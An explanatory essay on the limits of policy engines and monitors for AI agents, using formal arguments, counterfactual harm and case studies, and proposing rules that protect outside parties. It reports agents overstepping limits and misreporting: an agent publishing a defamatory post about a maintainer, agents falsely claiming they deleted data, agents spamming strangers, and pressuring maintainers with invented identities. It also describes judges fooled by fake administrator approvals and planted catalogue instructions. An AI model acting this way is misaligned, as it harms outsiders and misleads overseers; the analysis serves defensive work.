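A policy engine makes its decisions from a description of a run. FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, uses the tool, the recipients, and the labels on the call and its arguments. Other engines use more information, such as the monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which tracks messages, tool calls, their results, and which of these came from which.

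Write v(r) for the engine's description of run r, f for the rule, which returns "allow" or "block", and harm(r) for whether the run harms an outside party. The argument has three premises:

1. The engine decides from the description alone, so its decision on run r is f(v(r)).
2. A rule gives the same answer to the same input. If v(r₁) = v(r₂), then f(v(r₁)) = f(v(r₂)).
3. For some pairs of runs, v(r₁) = v(r₂), but r₁ harms an outside party and r₂ does not.

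For every such pair, the rule must either allow the harmful run or block the harmless one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule would then block both runs with the same probability.

The first premise describes how policy engines work, and the second is true of any fixed rule. Only the third depends on the harm, and it is false for some harms. For example, whether a payment takes the lunch agent over its £200 limit depends only on amounts the engine records, so a rule can decide every case correctly.

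### Two emails to a venue

Suppose a venue has quoted Alex £1,500 for a room. Alex tells the agent to reply that another venue has offered a similar room for £1,200, and to ask the first venue to match that price. In one run, the rival venue made this offer to Alex by phone, and in the other, Alex made it up. The agent has read only Alex's request, which is the same in both runs.

| | Real offer | Invented offer |
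|---|---|---|
| Tool | Send email | Send email |
| Recipient | The venue | The venue |
| Who influenced the email | Alex | Alex |
| Who may read it | Alex and the venue | Alex and the venue |
| Text | "Another venue has offered us £1,200" | "Another venue has offered us £1,200" |
| Did a rival offer £1,200? | Yes | No |

The runs differ only in the last row, which the engine's description does not include. Both emails pass the integrity check because Alex is trusted, and both pass the confidentiality check because the venue may read them. A stricter rule about tools, labels or recipients would block both emails.

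### Rules that read the content

An operator could have the engine pass each email to a judge, usually another language model. This would help if Alex had only asked for a lower price and the agent had invented the rival venue, because the judge could notice that the request mentions no other venue. But the two cases above have the same request and the same email, so a judge that reads only those can do no better than guess.

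Where the texts do differ, the guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, contrasts a cap on payments, which software can check exactly, with a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, which requires a fallible judgement about what counts as personal data. The information available to a judge sets a minimum rate of false blocks for each rate of missed violations. Combining several judges can't lower that minimum unless they have more information.

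A judge that checks each action can make an agent much less useful. Ray ran a small agent through 949 test episodes with and without such a judge. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the judge blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A second judge blocked only 12 per cent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and that reduction could be due to chance. These judges were small models, and larger ones would probably do better.

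Judges that read content can also be misled by it. Ray took descriptions of attacks and added a short note claiming an administrator's approval. At a fixed threshold, the share of attacks missed then rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

In the contracts that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, the parties can agree in advance on a model and a prompt to answer questions that no formula can, such as whether a hotel suits a family. They treat the model's answer as the truth. The system can then guarantee that the agent books only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, but not that the ratings are accurate.

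### Finer labels

The operator could record more about where the text came from instead of judging the text itself. A rule might require any rival offer to trace back to a message from another venue. This would stop an offer that the agent invented, but it would also block the real offer that Alex received by phone. It would let through an offer that the rival had since withdrawn, or one that a friend of Alex's sent while posing as a venue. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the same weakness in policies that draw finer distinctions, which can depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write.

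To separate the two emails with a new label, whoever assigns it must know whether the offer is real. Alex knows but has a reason to lie, and the venue doesn't know. The rival also knows, and could sign its quotes so that the engine could verify them. That would work if venues adopted a common format and were willing to let customers show their quotes to competitors.

Sometimes the harm depends on an event that hasn't happened when the engine checks the email, so nobody could know about it in time. For example, the venue might later turn away another customer because it expects Alex's booking.

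### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have studied the limits of monitoring since long before agents. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only stop it. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if:

- the policy judges each run by itself, without reference to other runs;
- once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it;
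- every violation becomes apparent after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are *safety properties*, a technical term for requirements that some specified bad thing never happen. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only needs to track whether the program has read one. Spending caps and limits on requests are also safety properties.

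A monitor usually can't enforce a duty to act. If a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else but can't make it deliver the goods. Ray proves a similar result for agents. A check before each action can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation, because it can't take back a payment if the confirmation never comes. A system that could hold the payment until the confirmation was ready could enforce the rule. Similarly, a policy engine can stop an agent from booking a second room, but it can't make the agent cancel a room that nobody will use.

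Even some safety properties can't be enforced by stopping the program. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after the program stops. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe.

"Never quote an invented offer" meets all three of Schneider's conditions. The violation happens when the agent sends the email, and no later step undoes it. The engine can't enforce the rule on the two emails because it lacks a fact that would make enforcement easy.

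### Policies that compare runs

Other policies can't be checked from one run, even with a complete record of it. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give the example of a service whose average response time over all its runs must be below one second. Whether one slow response is acceptable depends on how fast the others were.

Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the system satisfies it if

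T ⊆ P,

which we can check one run at a time. A *hyperproperty* is a set **H** of acceptable systems, and the system satisfies it if

T ∈ **H**.

Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because it compares runs that start with different secrets.

Stopping runs can turn an acceptable system into an unacceptable one. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and a policy that the set of possible outputs must not depend on the secret. The program satisfies this policy because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. If a monitor stopped every run except those that output the secret bit, the output would always reveal the secret.

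Two runs are enough to prove a violation of some hyperproperties, so an auditor can look for violations by running two copies of the system side by side. One such hyperproperty is the rule that an employer must treat equally qualified applicants alike. Another is the calendar rule that Pandey and colleagues studied, under which an agent may reveal when Alex is free but not why Alex is busy.

Pandey and colleagues tested how much the comparison matters by asking nine language models to approve or block each step of a pair of runs that broke the calendar rule. When the models judged each step separately, eight never blocked anything, and the ninth blocked something in 3 of 30 trials. When the models saw both runs together, eight detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

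In ordinary use, though, an auditor has to construct the second run, as with the paired CVs, and can reach only a statistical conclusion if the agent's answers vary. Pandey and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the calendar task and found no leaks in 80 trials, which does not rule out a leak rate of up to 3.7 per cent.

Comparing runs also doesn't solve the venue's problem. An auditor who puts the two emails next to each other has two identical emails.

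### Harm compared with what would have happened

The difference between the emails is in what would have happened without them. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, build on the most widely accepted definition of harm, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action with a default, such as giving a patient no treatment. If U measures how well off the person is, the harm in a simple case is

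max(0, U(default) − U(actual)).

When the outcome of the default is uncertain, they average this over the possibilities.

Suppose hosting the event costs the venue £900 and it agrees to charge £1,200. The default is an email that asks for a discount without mentioning a rival, and the venue would have refused that request.

| | Real offer | Invented offer |
|---|---|---|
| Venue's profit after the actual email | £300 | £300 |
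| Venue's profit after the default email | £0, because Alex books the rival | £600, because Alex pays £1,500 |
| Harm to the venue | max(0, 0 − 300) = £0 | max(0, 600 − 300) = £300 |

The email with the real offer leaves the venue better off than the default would have, while the lie costs it £300. Yet the venue earns the same profit in both runs, so even a record that included the final price would not distinguish them. Labels record where data came from and who may read it in the run that took place, but the middle row describes the default, which did not happen in either run.

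Records of many runs may not be enough either. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so the survival rate is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent.

Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent, so its survival rate is also 80 per cent. But treatment 1 harms nobody, while treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without it:

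0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent.

Survival figures alone can't reveal this difference. Finding it requires a causal model of how each treatment works.

One objection to the simple comparison is that it treats every failure to help as a harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but it seems wrong to say that Batman harmed him. The simple comparison would also imply that Alex harms every venue that the company could have booked but didn't.

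Beckers and colleagues respond by adding a default level of well-being, d. On their definition, an action harms someone only if it leaves them below d and causes them a worse outcome instead of a better one. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so d is his situation without them. Because the default differs, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

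The default also determines whether Alex's lie harmed the venue. If the venue was entitled to expect only what it would earn with no booking, then d = £0, and a profit of £300 leaves it unharmed. If it was entitled to an honest negotiation, then d = £600, and the lie harmed it. The second default seems right to me as a matter of fair dealing, but nothing in the run shows which default is correct.

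Beckers and colleagues consider this room for disagreement a strength, because people disagree about harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition classifies some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. On either account, someone has to supply the comparison from outside the run.

### Blocking both

The operator can still block both emails. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a stricter policy in place of one it can't check, at the risk of stopping harmless runs. For a rule over descriptions, this means blocking a description x whenever some run that fits it would be harmful:

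f(x) = block if harm(r) is true for some r with v(r) = x.

Taint tracking already does this for leaks, as with Alex's reply to Marco.

The downside of a rule over labels depends on how many harmless runs fit the same description as the harmful ones. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that agents send venues 1,000 emails quoting a rival offer, and that 980 of the offers are real and 20 are invented. Of the real offers, 700 arrived in writing, and agents forged written versions of five of the invented ones.

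| Rule (illustrative counts) | Invented offers sent | Real offers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Allow every email | 20 | 0 |
| Allow only offers that trace back to a message from another venue | 5 | 280 |
| Block every email that quotes a rival | 0 | 980 |

Blocking every email stops 49 honest messages for each lie. If each case had the same figures as Alex's, the venues this rule was meant to protect would avoid losing 20 × £300 = £6,000 to lies, but they would lose 980 × £300 = £294,000 in profit on bookings that went to rivals. The middle rule would save them £4,500 and cost them £84,000.

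Referring the emails to a person would mean 1,000 reviews, and if the reviewer is the user, the liars would approve their own lies.

Blocking both the harmful and the harmless runs works much better when the harmless ones are rare or unimportant. Legitimate traffic rarely carries a forged return address, for example, and any true tip the agent might have sent in the Philadelphia test would have been unimportant.

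## Harms to outside parties that the controls leave out

The lie to the venue is one of at least seven kinds of harm that can pass every check on labels, tools and destinations. Some depend on facts that no policy engine has, the problem described in the matched-runs argument. A rule could prevent others fairly easily, but current systems lack such rules because developers built these systems mainly to protect users.

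### A public attack on a volunteer

An agent can damage someone's reputation by publishing a mix of public facts and invented claims, without revealing a secret or entering a system it has no right to use.

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had submitted a change to make the library faster. He closed the request because matplotlib requires a person who understands the code to take part in every contribution. He later added that he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on, and that the team would have rejected the change anyway because the speed-up varied too much between machines.

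The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. The post attributed his decision to "insecurity, plain and simple" and presented invented details as facts. heise's *WTF* reports that it also complained that the agent's 36 per cent speed-up was unwelcome while Shambaugh's 25 per cent speed-up was fine. The agent apologised in a second post a day later.

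Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly from people who had followed a link to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers.

At first nobody knew who ran the agent. Its activity log covered 59 hours of continuous work, and it published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, though its operator could still have told it in advance to retaliate. The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The agent had run on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This isolation may have protected the operator's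 files, but it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish.

The post drew on public sources and appeared on the agent's own website, so a confidentiality rule would have allowed it. A strict integrity rule would have blocked the post because the agent had read untrusted pages, but it would have blocked the apology too. It would also block an accurate complaint about a maintainer who had treated someone unfairly.

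A narrower capability would have helped more. If the operator had let the agent do nothing except submit code to named projects, it would have had nowhere to publish an essay. An operator who wants an agent to write publicly could require approval for any post that names a person. Software can recognise names far more reliably than false accusations, but the rule helps only if the approver reads the post and cares whether it is fair.

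In the laboratory study *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), agents passed libellous claims to one another in one of eleven case studies. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six OpenClaw agents and tried to break them. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access.

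Flow rules could have prevented many of the other failures. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, which an integrity label can stop, and some disclosed sensitive information, which a reader set can stop. But a libellous message to a permitted recipient passes both checks. The study can't show how common any of these failures are, because the participants were looking for them and the agents had no restrictions on their tools. People also started most of the agents' actions, and the agents rarely worked independently, even when told to.

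### Harm the user wants

Sometimes a user wants to hurt someone, and the agent does exactly what the user asked. *Who Owns This Agent?* cites two such cases. A group suspected of working for the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on about thirty targets, and a person working alone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. The paper also describes how one romance-scam agent could talk to hundreds of victims, each of whom would see only the invented lover.

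Integrity labels don't prevent harm that the user asks for, because they treat the user's instructions as the most trusted input. The wording of an instruction may not reveal the harm either. A company testing its own security might tell an agent to "find a way into this server," but so might a criminal targeting someone else's server.

An employer's limits on the lunch agent apply regardless of what Alex wants, but someone who runs an agent on their own laptop can delete any rule they don't want to follow. Only a rule that someone else enforces, such as the clinic's list of who may change a booking, can restrain that person.

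For break-ins, a policy engine could apply a better rule and block an agent from attacking any machine unless the machine's owner has signed a permission naming it. Only the real owner can produce this permission, so it distinguishes a security test from a crime. The rule would also have stopped the agents in Anthropic's tests from attacking companies they mistook for practice targets. The romance scam has no equivalent document, since the victims agreed to talk.

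### Thanks that nobody asked for

AI Village is a public project that gives a group of agents a shared goal and lets them pursue it with little supervision. On 22 December 2025, its organisers told ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), each act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

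The agents mostly sent thank-you emails to strangers. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 on the first day. Opus also found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the programmer's email address, even if their profile hides it.

On Christmas Day, Opus thanked Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces Pike's reply that he could not remember being so angry. Two other well-known programmers also complained, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, whose entire message was "Stop." Gizmodo reports that Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, acknowledged Pike's "strong negative experience" but defended the experiment.

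The number of emails is uncertain. AI Digest's page refers to hundreds but counts 157 acts of kindness by Christmas Day, and some of those were messages between the agents. An AI model wrote the account, which includes a warning that it may contain mistakes.

A cap on emails to each recipient would not have helped, because one email was enough to anger Pike. A cap on the total would have reduced the number of people annoyed. The organisers chose a different rule after the complaints, which was that agents may not email anyone who hasn't contacted them first. If W is the set of people who have written to the agent, an email to r may go only if

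r ∈ W.

A policy engine can check AI Village's rule against the inbox without reading the message. The recipient check by Summers and colleagues would have been stricter, since it blocks all email when the task names nobody. AI Village apparently gave its rule to the agents as an instruction, and they obeyed it. The organisers then banned comments and code contributions on GitHub, where the agents had been planning to continue.

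The new rule would also block some useful emails. One recipient, who runs a chair-caning business, replied warmly to an email that the rule would have stopped. It would also prevent Alex's agent from asking a new venue for a quote. An operator could make an exception for recipients the user names, which would allow the request for a quote but not emails to a list of celebrities that the agent drew up itself.

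### Useful reports that overwhelm their readers

A cap on one operator can't help when the burden comes from hundreds of senders. Security reports written with AI have overloaded the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Most of the senders are people using AI tools, but autonomous agents could cause the same problem.

At first many of the reports were wrong. According to LWN, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, responded by adding a form on which reporters had to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning a reporter did little, because the same person could open a new account the next day. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

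The false reports then largely disappeared, but the total kept rising. *High-Quality Chaos*, an April 2026 post on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se, puts the rate of reports at about double that of 2025. Between 15 and 16 per cent of the reports identified a confirmed vulnerability, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. The maintainers therefore had to check six or seven reports for each real vulnerability, though many of the others pointed to ordinary bugs.

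By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times as many as in 2024. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that he spent almost all his working time on them and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He also acknowledged a benefit, since the team can fix each problem reported. No vulnerability found in the previous few years had been rated above medium severity.

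Any single report is therefore hard to call harmful. As with the restaurant's bookings, each operator's policy engine has data on only that operator's share of the total. Limiting each sender to one report would do nothing if every sender sent only one, and blocking even those would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed.

The recipient can limit the total number of reports. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026), Stenberg announced that the project would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except those covered by paid support contracts. daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) says the pause gave the maintainers time to review waiting changes, work on neglected parts of the code, fill gaps in the documentation and take holidays. Stenberg recalls only one person ignoring the notice, by writing to his private address.

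When Stenberg wrote that account, he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained from the pause, though he doubted it. He also expected a backlog of reports when submissions reopened. The project has since made a more lasting change, according to daniel.haxx.se. From 26 October, it wants low- and medium-severity reports filed as public GitHub issues and keeps only the serious ones private.

Senders' policy engines could apply such limits. If curl published the dates when it is closed to reports in a standard machine-readable format, an engine could hold a report until the project reopened. The sender would not need to know how busy the maintainers are. But the engine would need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to decide what counts as an emergency.

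### High prices without an agreement

Agents with different operators can also together produce a result that none could produce alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some failures arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can cover. For example, two sellers' agents can keep prices high without exchanging a message.

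Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each of them £6. A hundred customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper, or split evenly if the prices are equal. Each shop uses an agent told to maximise profit, and both charge £10. This invented example shows why the agents might not compete on price.

If one agent cuts its price to £9, it wins every customer until the other agent matches it the next morning.

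| | Profit per day for the shop that cuts its price |
|---|---|
| Both charge £10 | 50 × £4 = £200 |
| First day after the cut, before the rival responds | 100 × £3 = £300 |
| Every later day, with both at £9 | 50 × £3 = £150 |

The cut earns the shop an extra £100 on the first day and loses it £50 on each day after that, so from the fourth day on, the shop has made less in total than if it had left the price alone. An agent that learns this from its sales records will stop cutting prices, and so will its rival. If both kept undercutting each other, the price would fall towards £6, so when they stop, customers could together be paying almost £400 a day too much.

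Every step passes the usual checks. The rival's price is public, the shop owner is trusted, and the agent changes only its own shop's prices. The agents exchange no messages that a monitor could intercept.

A flow rule could forbid the rival's price from influencing the shop's own. But an agent that sold 50 lamps yesterday and none today can work out that the rival has cut its price, much as a postcode can reveal ethnicity. To prevent this, the rule would also have to hide the shop's own sales from the agent. And because competing and coordinating use the same information, the rule would stop the agent from looking up a rival's price to beat it, which customers want it to do.

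Someone who can observe both shops has more options. Reid and colleagues distinguish between deployments that one organisation governs, shared environments with agreed rules, and the open internet, which has no central authority. In a shared marketplace, the host could limit how often a shop may change a price. This would make cutting the price much more attractive. If the rival had to wait ten days before responding, the cut to £9 would earn an extra £1,000 first, and it would take twenty days at the lower profit to cancel that out.

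Such a limit changes the incentives but doesn't prove that anyone coordinated. The host still couldn't tell from the prices alone whether £10 was too high, because a rise in the cost of lamps could produce the same price. On the open internet, nobody can impose the limit.

### Pressure in a permitted conversation

A company's agent is entitled to talk to the company's customers. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a hypothetical agent assigned to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that messages designed to make people feel guilty work well, and it gradually escalates to harassment. The operator never asked for this, and the customer sees only the messages.

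Agents have already tried to pressure people in real conversations. During the UK AISI tests, an agent used invented identities to push a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. MJ Rathbun's post was also partly an attempt to shame matplotlib into accepting its change. Both attempts failed, but both targeted experienced maintainers with a clear reason to refuse.

Private information makes pressure more effective, and confidentiality rules do not restrict this use of it. Suppose a customer once told a video service's support team that she watched its films with her late father. When she tries to cancel, the agent mentions him. She may obviously read her own support record, so the check on the message is

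{customer} ⊆ {customer, company},

and the message goes out.

The operator could stop it with a rule that labels support records with the purpose for which the company collected them, and blocks any customer-retention message that a support record influenced. CaMeL already records where each value came from, so it has much of the information such a rule needs. But the agent would have to plan its messages without reading support records, or over-tainting would block everything it wrote.

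Another rule could end the conversation. Once the customer confirms that she wants to leave, the engine allows only one more message, confirming the cancellation. The rule needs only a record of her choice, and it would have ended the imagined harassment early.

The controls still leave out pressure that uses no private data and stops when asked. "You'll lose your discount if you leave" may be useful to one customer and may frighten another into keeping a service she can't afford, even though the tool, the sender and the words are the same. A model acting as a judge could check messages for threats or guilt-tripping, with the error rates that Ray found for such judges, but it couldn't distinguish these two customers from the message alone.

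### Failing to warn someone

An agent can also cause harm by doing nothing. In several of Shapira and colleagues' case studies, agents reported finishing tasks that they hadn't finished. Some said they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. In one case, an agent with no tool for deleting emails disabled its entire email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

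A person who is falsely told that a leaked password has been deleted has no reason to change it. The false report is an action, but the harm comes from the agent's failure to warn them instead.

A policy engine can't make an agent give a warning, any more than Schneider's monitor could make the seller deliver the goods. An operator can get around this where the duty to warn comes with something the agent wants to do:

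- A tool that cancels a meeting can notify everyone invited as part of the same operation, so the agent can't do one without the other.
- A deletion tool can check whether the file still exists and write the status message itself, which leaves the agent nothing to misreport.

Neither method works when the duty arises from something the agent reads. Suppose a supplier emails Alex that a batch of heaters may catch fire and mentions that the café next door bought one. Alex's agent reads the email while looking for an invoice. Its task gives it no reason to contact the café, so there is no call to which an operator could attach the duty.

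The agent might not be able to warn the café even if it tried. The email's label is {Alex, supplier}, and the café isn't in that set:

{café} ⊄ {Alex, supplier}.

The confidentiality rule blocks the warning, just as the owner-held label blocked Jane from reporting Mark's threats. An operator could add an exception for danger to life, but a model would have to recognise the danger, and an attacker could then use an email about an imaginary fire to persuade the agent to disclose almost anything. The safest practical rule is probably to have the agent promptly show Alex any email that suggests a danger to life. That makes a warning more likely, but the model still has to notice the danger and Alex has to pass the warning on.

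### One mistake passed along a chain

Labels usually apply only within the system that assigns them, so they don't track the effects an action has outside it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term *cross-layer cascade* for a failure that starts in one part of a system and spreads through its connections, such as when a poisoned document leads to an action. When the connections run between organisations, no single operator can trace the failure from start to finish.

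The attack on Shambaugh had an effect of this kind. The news site Ars Technica covered the story and attributed quotes to him that he had never written. His blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made up plausible quotes instead. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotes, and the reporter apologised. The site explained the withdrawal in such general terms that some readers came to doubt the original events.

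A rule from the agent's operator about the agent's own actions could have prevented those quotes only by stopping the original post. Ars Technica could have caught them with software that required every quotation to match text in a stored copy of its source, because no source contained them. Ordinary code can do this check, but it would not catch a real quotation from a page that is itself false, such as MJ Rathbun's.

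Errors in orders can grow as agents pass the orders on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a café's agent orders 400 bags of flour when the café needs 40. The wholesaler's agent and the mill's agent each add a reserve of 20 per cent to every order they pass on.

| | Correct order | Mistaken order | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café to wholesaler | 40 | 400 | 360 |
| Wholesaler to mill | 48 | 480 | 432 |
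| Mill to grain supplier, as bags of flour | 58 | 576 | 518 |

Each agent deals with an approved supplier and acts on an order from a genuine customer. The café may cancel within the hour, but by then the mill has bought grain it can't return. If the café had been catering for a festival, the same orders would have been correct, and the wholesaler and the mill would have had identical records.

The simplest protection is a limit at the start of the chain. The café could have its engine refer any order more than three times the usual size to a person. This would delay the festival order briefly and catch the mistake. The other firms could limit the damage with a shared form of taint tracking. If each order carried a reference to the one that prompted it, a cancellation at the café could reach the mill and the grain supplier automatically. Audit tools such as NeuroTaint trace influence through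 one operator's records, so the firms would first have to agree on a common format and on how much of their business to reveal to each other.

### Missing facts and missing rules

The upper half of the table lists harms that no rule based on labels can identify, and the lower half lists harms that a rule could prevent, along with those rules. None of the tests of agent systems described earlier included these rules, although some of the systems already record most of the information the rules would need. A few of the rules are limits or fixed procedures that don't use labels.

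| Harm to an outside party | Could a rule pick it out? | Missing fact or missing rule |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation built from public facts | No | Fair criticism can have the same sources, tools and readers |
| Lie dictated by a trusted user | No | The engine has no record of whether the statement is true |
| Too many useful reports from separate senders | No | Each sender knows only its own share of the total |
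| Prices that stay high without an agreement | No | Competing and coordinating use the same information |
| Persuasion that exploits a listener's weakness | No | The same message can inform one person and frighten another |
| Failure to warn a stranger about a danger the agent reads of | No | The agent requests no action that the engine could check |
| Mistaken order that resembles real demand | No | The order's records don't show what the customer needs |
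| Break-in at a machine whose owner has not agreed | Yes | Require a signed permission from the machine's owner |
| Reports sent to a project that has paused them | Yes | Hold the report until the project's published reopening date |
| Instant matching of every price cut | Yes | Let the marketplace limit how often a shop changes a price |
| Private details used to pressure the person they describe | Yes | Keep support records out of messages meant to retain customers |
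| Messages that continue after a refusal | Yes | Allow one confirmation and then block the recipient |
| False report that data is gone | Yes | Have the deletion tool check and write the status message |
| Meeting cancelled without notice | Yes | Combine the cancellation and the notice in one tool |
| Invented quotation in a published article | Yes | Require an exact match in a stored copy of the source |
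| Correction that stops at the first firm in a chain | Yes | Attach to each order a reference to the one that prompted it |

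## Who writes the rules, and what else protects outsiders

Most of the missing rules need no new technology, but each one makes someone's agent less useful and rarely protects the person who would have to write it.

### Who pays for an outward rule

Darapaneni and colleagues model how many of an agent's actions an operator should have people check. Let c be the cost of checking one action, h the expected harm from an unchecked one, and a the share of actions that nobody checks. Mistakes spread when other unchecked actions build on them, which the model represents with a factor β. The expected cost per action is

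T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

which is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), if that value lies between 0 and 1.

The answer depends on whose harm h includes. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a check costs £1, β is 1.5, and each unchecked action causes 80p of expected harm, 30p to the operator and 50p to strangers. An operator that counts all of this harm would leave 8 per cent of actions unchecked, while one that counts only its own 30p would leave 78 per cent unchecked. Economists call the strangers' 50p an *externality*, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

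In one of the book's examples, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's catalogue page that contains a planted instruction to treat a rival supplier's quotes as unavailable. The agent places forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price before the monthly review. The buyer can find the overpayment in its own accounts, but the rival has no way to learn why it lost the orders.

People turn off even the controls that protect them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with the company's coding agent start with permission checks bypassed. Those checks mostly protect the user's own files and secrets, so users will probably be even less willing to accept a rule that slows the agent down to protect a stranger.

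Reid and colleagues argue that competition adds to the problem, because an organisation whose agents hold back from a shared resource will lose out to others whose agents don't. They cite simulations in which language models jointly managed fisheries and pastures and usually exhausted them quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. They conclude that whoever governs the shared environment has to enforce the limits.

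If a malicious operator deletes the rules, the model may still refuse to help. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes two ways around that refusal. The operator can run a model that never had safety training, which takes hardware and skill, or look for a prompt that overrides the training.

### Reasons to adopt the rules anyway

The threat of a penalty can make an operator take strangers' losses into account. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, an organisation saves money by complying with a rule if

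k < ρ(F + L),

where k is the cost of complying, F the penalty and L the damage to its reputation. The probability ρ is the chance that a breach happens and that a regulator detects and punishes it. Their example uses the maximum penalty for inadequate safeguards under India's data protection law, 2.5 billion rupees. If complying costs 100 million rupees and the damage to reputation would be 1 billion, complying is cheaper whenever ρ is above 2.9 per cent.

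ρ is often the weak point when agents cause harm. If nobody can work out whose agent flooded a website, ρ is close to zero and a larger fine has little effect.

Voluntary precautions can also reduce liability. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system that included alerts about counterfeit goods, which helped it win a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany. YouTube built a system to detect copyrighted videos, and a plaintiff then limited its claims to material posted before the system existed. Both companies were protecting outsiders who could afford to sue, but a gym customer who loses a place on a waitlist poses much less of a legal threat.

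Enforcement is most dependable when the operator doesn't control the enforcer, as with the internet providers that adopted BCP 38. A marketplace could write usage limits into its terms and suspend agents that break them. A malicious operator couldn't switch those limits off, though it could take its agent to another site.

The company that supplies an agent can also choose its default mode. In August 2026, Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second model reviews risky actions instead of the user doing so. Anthropic also stopped charging users on those plans for the review. Users can still choose a less safe mode, but companies are more likely to keep a control that saves them time. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, though these users may differ from others in other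 ways.

### What agency law requires

The law of agency governs people who act for someone else, called the *principal*. It separates an agent's duties to the principal from its duties to the third parties it deals with. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have focused on making an AI agent follow its user's wishes and have neglected both loyalty and third parties.

Loyalty belongs to the first group. If you send someone to buy goods for $10,000 and they find them for $9,000, they may not keep the difference. Three other rules protect the seller:

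- *Disclosure*: an agent who hides the fact that they act for someone else can be personally liable for the payment.
- *Apparent authority*: if the principal gives the agent a job title and business card that suggest authority to sign a contract, the contract can bind the principal even if the agent exceeded its instructions.
- *Warranty of authority*: an agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for the seller's resulting loss.

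The first and third rules rely on the threat of a lawsuit against the agent, which has no effect on software. Riedl and Desai therefore propose that developers train agents to disclose whom they represent, and suggest that courts may hold developers liable if they don't. In their example, bots reserve restaurant tables and resell them. With reliable disclosure, a restaurant could accept a regular customer's agent and refuse a reseller's.

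An agent's loyalty to its principal can harm outsiders. For example, an agent might invent a rival offer to get its principal a lower price from a venue. Riedl and Desai exclude illegal acts from the duty of loyalty, so the agent could not use loyalty to justify fraud, but the exclusion doesn't cover the many harmful acts that are legal.

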